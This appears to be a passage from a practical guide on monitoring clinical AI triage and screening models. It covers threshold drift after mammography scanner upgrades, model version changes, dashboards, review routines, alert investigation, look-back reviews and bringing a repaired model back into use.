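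7. Resolve the conflict openly. The department could get labels faster, spend more hours on false alarms or use fewer charts. With two charts, the limit is ln(24 × 2) = 3.9, which the CUSUM passes in month 6.
8. Simulate a stable year, a slow decline and a sudden failure with the department's own case numbers, and write down the limits before monitoring starts.

Prathapan has presented AIM-CU, an FDA tool that chooses CUSUM settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates how long it would take to detect a given drop in performance. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on breast cancer software, CUSUM detected a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. The tests covered only abrupt changes, so a department worried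 about slow decline should still run its own simulation.

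## Checks after equipment, software or model changes: evidence from breast screening

Some faults appear overnight, such as when an upgrade to a scanner's software makes a triage model's scores jump while its threshold stays the same. The best-documented examples come from breast screening, where AI usually acts as an extra reader and does not order a queue. The AI scores each woman's mammograms and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score is at or above the threshold. Its recall rate therefore corresponds to a triage model's flag rate, and a cancer scored below the threshold corresponds to a critical case that a triage model fails to flag. Roughly one woman in 100 has cancer, about the same share as in the running example.

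### A software upgrade in north-east Scotland

Researchers ran a commercial tool called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from Grampian, taken between 2016 and 2019. The region's five mammography machines were all the same model, and nobody had evaluated Mia on that model before. Mia's scores run from 0 to 1, and the vendor had preset a threshold of 0.1117. At this threshold, Mia recalled 48.3% of women in the 45,444 examinations kept for testing, while the screening service recalled about 5%. The AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the women well, but the preset threshold was wrong for these machines.

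The vendor used a separate set of local examinations to calculate a new threshold, 0.2938. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% for images made with the machines' old software, but between 23.8% and 38.6% for images made with the new software. Information stored in the image files showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade, which four of the machines received on different dates. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher after the upgrade than before.

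The vendor then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new, and the overall recall rate was 13.0%. The post-upgrade images contained so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more cases from one machine to make the new version's threshold reliable.

At the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 298 at the preset threshold. It would also have recalled about 16,000 fewer women. That is a good tradeoff for a second reader, but a triage department with spare capacity might choose a lower threshold.

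### Why the same order gives a different result

A mammography machine sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to turn the raw X-ray signal into a picture people can read. An upgrade can change these steps in ways a radiologist hardly sees, and the AI may then give all images from that machine higher or lower scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated such an upgrade by sharpening one scanner's images. The balance between sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold changed immediately. When they tested their model on scanners from three manufacturers it had not been trained on, the AUC held up, but the threshold no longer gave the intended balance.

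In the running example, suppose the scores of the department's critical and non-critical cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 critical ones. The table shows the effects of an upward shift in scores large enough to triple the number of flagged cases, as in Grampian, and of a downward shift of the same size.

| Change in all scores | Cases flagged | Critical cases flagged | Critical cases not flagged | Flagged cases that are critical |
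|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 3,000 | 98 | 2 | 3% |
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 9% |
| Downward | 240 | 69 | 31 | 29% |

The AUC is 0.97 in all three rows because the order of the cases is the same. After the upward shift, staff have to read three times as many cases flagged as urgent, nearly all of them false alarms, and somebody complains within days. After the downward shift, the urgent list is short and almost a third of its cases are critical, so the model appears to have improved, although it now misses three times as many critical cases.

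Staff who read the 1,000 highest-scoring cases would still find the same 90 critical ones, but they can't select cases this way if the tool gives only a yes or a no.

### Evidence for the downward shift

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured both directions with three AI systems on Swedish screening images. They set each system's threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied it to images from another's.

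| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

In the case shown in the second row, a manager would see false positives fall by up to three quarters. The missed cancers would come to light only later, when women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening. In Sweden's ordinary double reading, a radiologist might still find some of these cancers.

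The problem is harder to see when a programme uses several kinds of machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme with three kinds of machine. At the best single threshold, a score of 23 out of 100, the AI flagged 18.6% of all mammograms. It flagged 23.5% of those from Siemens machines and 22.7% from GE machines, but only 5.0% from Philips machines, even though radiologists had found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips images than on the others. The AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers on Philips images, compared with 4 of 82 on images from the other two kinds of machine.

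Separate thresholds helped only partly. With a threshold of 16 for Philips, the AI still missed 8 of the 33. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and they advise against using an AI on a machine where recalibration isn't enough. Their thresholds may also look better than they are, because the study had too few cancers to set them on one group of women and test them on another.

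The threshold was too high for the GE images in Sweden and for the Philips images in Switzerland. The manufacturer therefore doesn't predict the direction of the shift, and each combination of AI and machine needs its own test.

### One queue fed by several machines

Ranking by capacity protects a department against score shifts only if the scores of all cases shift together. If scores drop on only one machine, its cases move down the queue relative to cases from the others. The median Philips cancer in the Swiss study scored 28, and somewhere between 13% and 23% of all Siemens mammograms scored higher than that. In a shared queue, those mammograms would have ranked ahead of a typical Philips cancer.

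Suppose half of the cases in the running example come from a scanner whose upgrade lowers their scores by the amount in the first table. The department still reviews the top 1,000 cases promptly. The number of critical cases below the capacity line rises from 5 to about 11 of the upgraded scanner's 50, and falls from 5 to about 3 for the other scanners. The overall capture rate falls from 90% to 86%, which could easily be due to chance.

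The upgraded scanner's share of the prompt places is a much clearer sign, falling from 50% to about 21%. The department can calculate it on any day without labels. A department with a fixed capacity should therefore track this share for each machine.

### Google's test in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers expected a shift and planned for it. They first tested Google's mammography AI on past examinations of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. They then ran it live at two London services for about two months in 2023 and 2024, without letting its results affect care.

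The researchers had set the initial thresholds with data from around 2016. Outcomes would take too long to arrive, so after about two weeks they checked the recall rate instead. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader did.

| | First reader, initial period | AI, initial threshold | First reader, later period | AI, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
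| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The adjustment brought the first service exactly to the limit, but the second remained more than three points above it. Two weeks of data can improve a threshold without being enough to set it accurately. The AI's ranking had hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the past and the live data.

Newer machines were one likely cause. In the past examinations, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women differed.

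Kelly and colleagues chose a sensible early signal, because all 9,266 live examinations included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure a change in sensitivity within weeks. But the two limits they describe, on the recall rate and on the number of cases needing a further opinion, are upper limits, so the AI would have met them even if its scores had shifted downward. A triage department also needs a lower limit to detect such a shift.

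### When an update also changes the order

Adjusting a model's threshold can't correct a change in how it ranks patients. A software upgrade can also improve one model and worsen another in the same hospital. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) examined ultrasound software that uses wave speed to measure the stiffness of breast lumps. Doctors measured the same 385 patients with the old and new versions, and the average reading rose from about 3 to 5 metres per second. Two models trained on old readings became better at separating malignant from benign lumps, with AUCs rising from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third model's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847.

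Updates to the AI itself can reorder cases too. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, had two versions of the commercial tool Transpara score the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall, giving the top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, compared with 642 for the older one. The share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a change that a department with 10,000 cases a month couldn't have distinguished from chance.

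| | Moved up to the top score | Dropped out of the top score | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 58 | 11 | +47 |
| Cancers found between screenings (200) | 23 | 24 | −1 |

Thirty-five cancers dropped out of the top group. Of the 24 found between screenings, both radiologists had originally read 20 as normal, so a reader would probably not have caught them. Of the 10 invasive cancers found at screening that dropped out, six were of the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a radiologist could review every one.

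Most departments should still install an update like this one, but they should count gains and losses separately, because 47 cancers changed category even though the net change was only −1.

### How often the equipment changes

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines in use in 2023 and early 2024. There were seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. Radiation doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard, and at least one clinic had its own image processing. In one region's records since 2011, between two and six versions of the Hologic software were in use at any one time. The audit shows how much the inputs to an AI model can vary, but it did not run any AI on the images, so it did not measure the effect on scores.

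Some hospitals try to prevent hardware and software changes. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women in Grampian in 2023. The service paused all such changes to its machines during the study because of the earlier jump. The vendor had recommended recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from the older data. At one of these thresholds, Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study.

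The researchers suggest natural variation or a software change before the study began as possible explanations. With this many women, random sampling alone is an unlikely explanation. Pausing updates for seven months is feasible for a study, but a hospital that uses a triage model for years will have to install them, some for security.

### What to record

The Grampian researchers could explain the jump because each image file recorded the software that had made it. Besides the model version, a triage department should save the following with every score:

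- the threshold in force
- the individual scanner, its model and its full software version
- the image-processing settings, the dose setting and any replaced parts, such as a detector

The scanner's software version alone isn't enough to identify the processing settings. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five combinations of settings within a single group of software versions. Manufacturers also store these settings in different places in the file, sometimes as codes without a key, and some entries are missing or wrong. Experts can disagree about which version caused a problem. The Grampian study attributes its threefold jump to an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mackenzie and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold jump after version 1.10.0.412. Copying the complete version string from the file avoids this confusion.

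The department can use saved versions to explain a jump only after it has happened, so it also needs a change log. The people who maintain scanners, networks and AI would enter each planned change beforehand, with its date and the machines affected. If engineers couldn't install an update without an entry, the monitoring team would have time to collect figures from before the change. This matters because, as Mackenzie and colleagues point out, some updates can't be reversed.

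It also helps to upgrade one scanner and wait before upgrading the others. If its flag rate jumps while theirs stay level, a change in the patients is an unlikely cause.

### Testing before and after

Stored test images predate any new scanner software, so the right comparison depends on what is changing.

| Change | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the triage model | Both versions score the same recent cases | The old version must still be available |
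| New processing software on a scanner | Old and new software process the same raw images, and the model scores both | Hospitals rarely keep raw images |
| New processing software, no raw images | The model scores images of a breast-like test object before and after | The software may treat the object differently from a patient |
| New scanner, part or dose setting | The first few hundred patients' scores are compared with earlier ones | The patients may differ |

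The department should test a new model version on at least a month of recent cases as well as the fixed set. It can then list every known critical case that crosses the capacity line in either direction, as Larsen and colleagues did for the top score.

### A threshold for each version

If the order of cases is intact, the department can set a provisional threshold without labels by choosing the score that flags the same share of cases as before:

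new threshold = the score with the same share of new cases below it as the old threshold had of old cases

Roschewitz and colleagues automated a more general form of this. Their program adjusts all of a scanner's scores to match the earlier distribution without changing their order. Because this puts scores from different scanners on one scale, it could also correct the order of a shared queue. In their simulations, 250 new examinations were enough to restore most of the balance, and 500 gave stable results.

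If the department uses 500 cases to set a single threshold with a target flag rate of 10%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%. The department should therefore recalculate the threshold as more cases arrive.

The method assumes that critical cases are as common as before and that the model still ranks them as well as it did. If a winter surge starts in the week of the upgrade, matching the old flag rate will hide it. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes.

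A provisional threshold also needs confirmation from labelled cases, and 500 new cases contain only about five critical ones. Adding critical cases from before the upgrade could distort the threshold. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using cancers from Philips machines and healthy women from GE machines, the systems detected 4% to 18% fewer cancers in the mixed population. Critical and non-critical cases should therefore come from the same machines, software versions and period.

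### How long to watch the flag rate

After a change, the department should chart each affected scanner's flag rate separately, with upper and lower limits. If a scanner produces 250 cases a week and the model normally flags 10% of them, or 25, limits three standard deviations either side are about 11 and 39. A shift as large as the one in Grampian would raise the count to about 75 or lower it to about 6, so the department would notice it within a week.

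Smaller shifts take longer to detect. A fall from 10% to 8% reaches the three-sigma limit only after about 2,000 cases, which is eight weeks for this scanner. Eight weeks of close monitoring is therefore reasonable here before returning to the usual charts. The baseline should be the scanner's own record before the change, adjusted for season if necessary.

The department should also count cases that received no score. In the 2023 Grampian study, an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 29% of eligible women never reached the AI. A flag rate calculated only from scored cases would have looked normal.

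### Updates to hosted language models

A department might also use a language model on a vendor's servers to rank referral letters or patient messages. The vendor can then change the model without the hospital installing anything. Some vendors offer dated versions that stay fixed until withdrawn, alongside a general name that always leads to the newest version. A triage system should use a dated version. The department should save the version name, the full text of the instructions and the settings with every score, because its own staff can also shift the scores by rewording an instruction.

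Before a vendor withdraws a version, the department can run the old and new versions side by side on a month of cases. If it didn't do this, it can still score old cases with the new version and compare the results with the saved scores. The Norwegian figures come from an image classifier, so departments can't use them to predict how many cases a language-model update will move, and each has to measure this itself.

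Coarse scores can also make it impossible to restore the original flag rate by moving the threshold. Suppose a language model rates urgency from 1 to 5, giving 3% of cases a 5, 7% a 4 and 20% a 3, and the department promptly reviews everything rated 4 or 5. A new version then moves half of the 4s down to 3. The 4s and 5s now make up 6.5% of cases, and including the 3s raises the total to 30%, so no threshold flags the original 10%. The department could ask the model for a finer score or have a nurse sort the 3s. Either solution changes the triage process, so the department should test it the same way as the vendor's update.

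## Dashboards, reviews and what to do when an alert fires

A control chart helps patients only if somebody looks at it and knows what to do when a value crosses the limit. Few hospitals have published how they organise this work. A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage, with limited evidence from live use. Monitoring led to action more readily when hospitals had tied it to a corrective procedure.

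### Mayo Clinic's routine for 17 algorithms

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring. It describes how the radiology department at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that its own staff developed. Most of them outline organs, measure them or process images, and do not rank cases.

Every day, software emails IT staff about technical failures or high memory use, and users file tickets about errors they notice. Every week, the team checks dashboards and control charts of run counts, failures and changes in the images and patients. It also gets an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for feedback.

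The weekly run counts for two algorithms fell to zero, which revealed that scans were no longer being routed to them. The first algorithm traces nerve pathways on brain MRI scans. Its routing rules relied on a text description of the scan, which somebody had changed. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rules. The second algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut it off. The team retired it because another model was already available.

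A total count would have hidden both failures, because the body composition algorithm accounts for about 8,200 of the 10,400 weekly runs, while the nerve pathway algorithm averages 29, or 0.3%. A triage department should therefore count cases separately for each scanner and site. An algorithm that averages four runs a week will have a week with none about once a year by chance, so staff should be slower to react when counts are very small.

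Mayo took much longer to explain a gradual fault. During 2024, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the brain and neck failed more and more often. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate rose for much of the year, but its running average stayed below 5%. The annual review pooled the cases and traced most of the failures to new CT scanners, which produced large, thinly sliced images that the algorithm could not process. The specialists' median turnaround was 44 minutes without the algorithm's output, compared with 19 minutes with it. A department should show the monthly figure next to any running average, and pool its failures every quarter.

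Mayo's system measures use and technical failure much better than accuracy. It counts how often radiologists accept, reject or send back results for only four algorithms, and it keeps human-corrected outlines for three. For the others, the team learns of wrong outputs mainly from tickets. Run counts would be even less informative for a triage model, since a model that reversed the whole queue would run just as often.

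### What belongs on the first screen

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) reports that each monitoring plan at Stanford Health Care specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The first screen of a dashboard should likewise show only figures that someone would act on.

The table shows a first screen for the department in the running example, six months into the slow decline. It assumes that labels take a month to arrive.

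| Figure | Latest value | Delay | Act if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without a score | 1 of 333 yesterday | None | 6 or more, or a scanner has no scored cases |
| Oldest unread case | 9 hours | None | Over the maximum wait |
| Flag rate | 9.8% of 2,333 cases last week | None | Below 8.1% or above 11.9% |
| Stored critical cases above the capacity line | 18 of 20, none moved | None | Any case crosses the line |
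| Critical cases that waited over 60 minutes | 4 of 100 | 1 month | 9 or more |
| Capture rate | 84 of 100 (95% interval 76% to 90%) | 1 month | CUSUM above 5, now 4.0 |

Each figure should appear next to its sample size and delay, because both affect how to interpret it. The interval around "84%", for example, shows that chance alone could nearly explain the fall from 90%. The screen should also show the share of cases with labels, separately for those above and below the capacity line, because labels for low-ranked cases usually arrive later. If either share is lower than usual for a month of that age, the capture rate is provisional.

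In some fields, the delay depends on which label is used. For sepsis, *Validation is not enough* estimates that a diagnosis from coding or chart review takes days to weeks, while a transfer to intensive care is known within hours or days but depends on local policy. Whether staff acknowledge an alert and how long they take to act on it can be tracked without labels.

The top of the screen should list recent equipment and software changes, along with any open alerts and the person handling each one. A second, more detailed screen can show the rank percentile of every known critical case, counts by subtype and scanner, and the distribution of each input.

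Mayo's Control Tower, a separate model that scores inpatients by their likely need for palliative care, has a useful screen of this kind. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a table of all 126 inputs that analysts can sort by drift or by importance to the model, so they can start with the changes most likely to matter. The opening screen plots two weeks of scores on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, because most scores are close to zero. A triage department also needs the logarithmic scale, because down-ranked cases are among the low scores.

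### Who reviews what, and when

| When | What to review | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Unscored cases, failed jobs, counts by scanner, overdue cases | IT staff, through automatic alerts; the senior clinician on shift for overdue cases |
| Weekly | Flag rate and share of prompt places by scanner, stored test cases, new equipment or codes, overrides, tickets | Analyst on duty |
| Monthly | Control charts of missed critical cases and waits, each newly found down-ranked case | Clinical lead, data scientist and IT lead |
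| Quarterly | Pooled subgroups and random reviews, causes of failures, false alarms, baseline changes, a practice run of the fallback | Oversight committee |

A clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional attend the monthly review. IHI describes some organisations that share responsibility for each model among these three roles. The meeting should cover the individual down-ranked cases as well as the charts, because a clinician may notice that the cases share a scanner or a type of finding.

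The quarterly review is there to catch problems that the monthly charts miss or that nobody acts on. In the slow decline, the model misses 36 critical cases in the first quarter after the audit and 45 in the second, compared with a normal 30. The second figure is nearly three standard deviations above normal, so reviewers should question it even if nobody has acted on the charts.

Routine checks can be quick. Four people took turns monitoring Control Tower, each for a month at a time. The person on duty checked the platform every Monday and Thursday. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year. The model's developer was not on the rota, because that person's job was to retrain the model when necessary.

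*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance and system updates.

### Finding the cause of an alert

When an alert fires, the analyst should first check that the data are complete. The software that extracts labels from reports may have changed, or one site's reports may not have loaded. The analyst can then recalculate the figure using only complete cases, in both the current period and the baseline. If the new figure no longer triggers the alert, the department has found a fault in its monitoring and should fix it promptly, because missing data could also hide a real decline.

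If the alert stands, the analyst can work through the possible causes in this order:

1. **Routing:** Compare the number of cases each scanner produced with the numbers that got a score and reached the reading list. Any gap points to a routing fault.
2. **Inputs:** Look for missing values, new codes, and new equipment or software since the last normal week.
3. **Case mix:** Check whether stored critical cases keep their scores but rank lower among current cases. If so, more high-scoring cases are arriving, and the department may need more capacity instead of a new model.
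4. **Threshold:** Check whether critical cases rank as high as before but fewer exceed the cutoff. In that case, the order is sound and only the threshold needs changing.
5. **Model:** Rescore the stored cases. Changed scores point to an update. If their scores are the same and the other checks found nothing, the model may no longer fit current patients or the current definition of a critical case.

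This order puts quick checks for common faults first. Most of Control Tower's errors came from technical infrastructure, such as an expired certificate or a database that was unavailable during nightly updates. In one case, the hospital adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The model didn't recognise the code, so the number of troponin blood tests it counted slowly fell, which looked like a gradual change in the patients. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input.

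The analyst can test a suspected cause by correcting it and rescoring the critical cases behind the alert. In month 7 of the slow decline, the model places 17 critical cases below the line instead of 10, so fixing the true cause should move about seven back above it. If only two move, there is probably another fault.

### Protecting cases before the repair

Critical cases keep arriving during the investigation. If an update has raised monthly misses from 10 to 30, the model down-ranks an extra critical case every day and a half. In month 7 of the slow decline, it down-ranks an extra one about every four days. A reasonable rule is to protect cases the same day after a sudden failure, and within one working day of any other confirmed alert if the cause is still unknown.

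| Measure | Use it when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter maximum wait | Few enough cases would reach the limit | Some harmless cases move to the front |
| Extra capacity | The misplaced cases are just below the line | Staff time |
| Separate list for the affected cases | The fault affects one scanner, site or identifiable type of case | Somebody has to divide the prompt places fairly |
| Arrival order | The model does no better than chance, or its output misleads staff | Correctly prioritised cases lose their places |

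A shorter maximum wait is usually the quickest option and limits the longest delays. Extra capacity works well for the update in the running example, because the 20 additional misses rank at the 15% mark. Reviewing the top 1,600 cases promptly instead of the top 1,000 would catch them all. At 10 minutes a case, this would take another 100 hours a month, so it can only be temporary.

If one upgraded scanner produces half of a department's cases but those cases get lower scores, the department can put them on a separate list. It reserves 500 of its 1,000 prompt-review places for that scanner's cases and ranks them only against each other. If the upgrade has not changed their order, this removes the disadvantage without turning the model off.

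Switching the model off often does more harm than leaving it on. In the earlier queueing example, with a reader who is busy 80% of the time, returning to arrival order shortens the average wait by less than four minutes for critical cases the model misses, but lengthens it by 31 minutes for those it captures. Even if the capture rate has fallen to 70%, switching the model off would raise the share of critical cases that wait over an hour from 8% to 24%.

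A model gives critical cases a shorter average wait than arrival order does if its capture rate exceeds the share of all cases it prioritises. For example, a model that moves 40% of cases to the front has to capture more than 40% of the critical ones. The department should apply this test to the lower end of the capture rate's confidence interval, and separately to any group that the fault may affect. If referring doctors already mark urgent requests, the model has to beat the order based on those marks instead of arrival order.

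The time a model saves also differs between lists. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* summarises a study in which AI cut the median time to a report for flagged, non-urgent head scans from 512 to 19 minutes. In another study, the mean time for flagged scans fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients and from 390 to 352 for inpatients, with no significant change for emergency patients. A hospital with similar results could switch off the model on its emergency list with little delay to reports, but switching it off on the outpatient list would add an average of about ten hours per flagged scan.

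Whichever measure the department chooses, it should keep the model scoring cases in the background, because it will need those scores to find the cause and test the repair.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

A hospital may also suspend a model because staff can't cope with its alerts. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the health-records company Epic that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

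*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table gives daily averages across all 24 hospitals.

| Days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 15 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
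| 14 to 20 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share rose partly because fewer patients came to the hospitals and partly because there were 43% more alerts a day. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the original 953 alerts would have made up 14% of the smaller total. The share also gave an earlier warning than the count, because it started to rise in the second week, when there were slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic.

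It is unclear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious, explaining that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that withdrew the model. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. The hospital may have been right to suspend the model either way, but it could not have repaired it using only an alert count.

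Michigan later ended the suspension and used the same version for alerts until it installed a successor in late 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at Michigan and three other health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 (at Michigan) to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

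### Running a look-back

Once a department has confirmed that a fault pushed critical cases below the capacity line, it should look for the affected patients without waiting for the repair. Ireland's Health Service Executive uses look-back reviews when a hazard may have harmed a number of people. Its *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022) sets out four steps: a preliminary assessment, a risk assessment to decide whether to go further, an audit and a recall.

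For a triage model, the look-back period should start at the last test the model passed and end when the department began protecting cases. Checking the month before the start date is a useful safeguard. If that month also has unusually many misses, the fault began earlier and the period needs extending.

Comparing two versions of the model can shorten the search considerably. Suppose the department discovers the faulty update after three months, when 27,000 cases have been ranked below the line. It rescores all cases with the old version and lists those that the old version puts above the line and the new one put below. In the running example, this leaves 60 cases, all critical. A real update would also move many harmless cases across the line, but the list would usually be far shorter than 27,000.

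This method can't find critical cases that both versions miss. It also fails if a new scanner caused the problem, because no version scores the images correctly. The department then has to rely on radiologists' reports, later outcomes and random reviews of low-ranked cases.

Staff should start with cases that nobody has read, then move to patients who could still benefit from treatment. In radiology, most of the scans will already have a report, so staff will mainly need to find out whether the delay caused harm. The department should contact any patient who needs further care or may have been harmed. NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) says the aim of a recall is to limit harm and focus on the patient's continuing care. In Australia, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Lookback* page gives health services in New South Wales a sample letter for patients, which is easier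 to adapt before an incident than during one.

### Repairing the model and bringing it back

Retraining is rarely the right first step. The Control Tower team recommends fixing faults in the data supply first, and retraining only after a significant and lasting loss of performance that those faults don't explain. If the trouble began with a new model version, the department can go back to the previous one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining or redesigning it when clinicians change how they define a condition.

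A department can also stop sending the model any cases it can't handle, as Mayo did with the large CT images. In a triage system, a case without a score may then end up at the back of the queue. The department has to queue these cases separately, for example on a list read in order of arrival.

Before the model orders the queue again, it should pass three tests:

- The critical cases behind the alert return above the capacity line in about the expected number.
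- No stored critical case newly falls below the line.
- On recent labelled cases, the lower end of the confidence interval for the capture rate is above the department's minimum.

If the minimum is 85%, a month of labels is not enough for the last test. Capturing 90 of 100 critical cases gives an interval of about 83% to 94%, while capturing 270 of 300 gives 86% to 93%. The department can often run this test in a day by rescoring the past three months of cases. If a new scanner caused the fault, however, the department can use only cases from after the scanner was installed.

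Waiting three months for those cases could do more harm than bringing the model back early. In the queueing example with a moderately busy reader, reading in arrival order leaves 21 more of every 100 critical cases waiting over an hour than using a model with 90% capture, or about 63 more over three months. The model can therefore return provisionally once it clearly outperforms the fallback, as long as the department keeps the shorter maximum wait and reviews extra low-ranked cases until the model meets the full standard.

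Staff need to know the model's status at all times. Control Tower has four coloured messages: blue for normal operation, green for a minor change in layout, yellow for possible problems such as day-old scores, and red for a fault serious enough that staff should not use the model. The yellow message leaves clinicians to decide whether to use the model, which is too vague for a triage list, where the order affects every patient. A better message would name the affected cases and give a specific instruction, such as "read scanner B's cases in arrival order until Friday".

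### How monitoring fails in practice

Staff who receive too many alerts may stop looking at them closely. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends agreeing on an alert budget before launch, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift. If alerts keep increasing without a matching increase in clinical action, the hospital should adjust the model, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawing the model. Monitoring alerts also need a budget. If the quarterly review finds that nearly all of a chart's alerts were false, the committee should raise the chart's limit or drop the chart before staff learn to ignore it.

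Monitoring can also fail because nobody is responsible for it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, most of whom knew that models get worse over time. They described mostly improvised monitoring, and many failures were found by chance. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions have an incentive not to look for problems, since they may escape liability for harm they didn't know about. Some interviewees were recruited through personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't establish how common these problems are.

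Even a committed team can neglect its most important work. The Control Tower team planned to collect patient outcomes, but dropped the project as other tasks piled up and monitored the model's scores instead. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends naming a clinical owner and agreeing on metrics, review dates and a way to report incidents before deployment. It also makes the hospital responsible for local oversight, even when a vendor supplies the model. The owner needs a deputy and protected time. When the pandemic reduced Mayo's IT staff, repairs that had taken a day took up to a week.

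Reviewers may also trust the order too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography tool that made radiologists less likely to detect disease because they relied on it. On a triage list, readers may take less care with low-ranked scans, and the findings they miss would inflate the capture rate. A department can check by having a second reader review some low-ranked scans without seeing their rank or the first report. If the first reader missed more findings in low-ranked scans than in equally difficult high-ranked ones, the order is probably influencing how people read.

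Overrides are often the least used evidence. An override happens when somebody opens a case ahead of its place in the queue, perhaps because a worried doctor has phoned. Suppose staff do this for half of all down-ranked critical cases. After the software update, 30 critical cases a month are below the line, but only 15 of them wait their full turn, so waiting times make the fault look smaller than it is. Overrides of critical cases triple from 5 to 15, and the department can see this as soon as staff read the scans.

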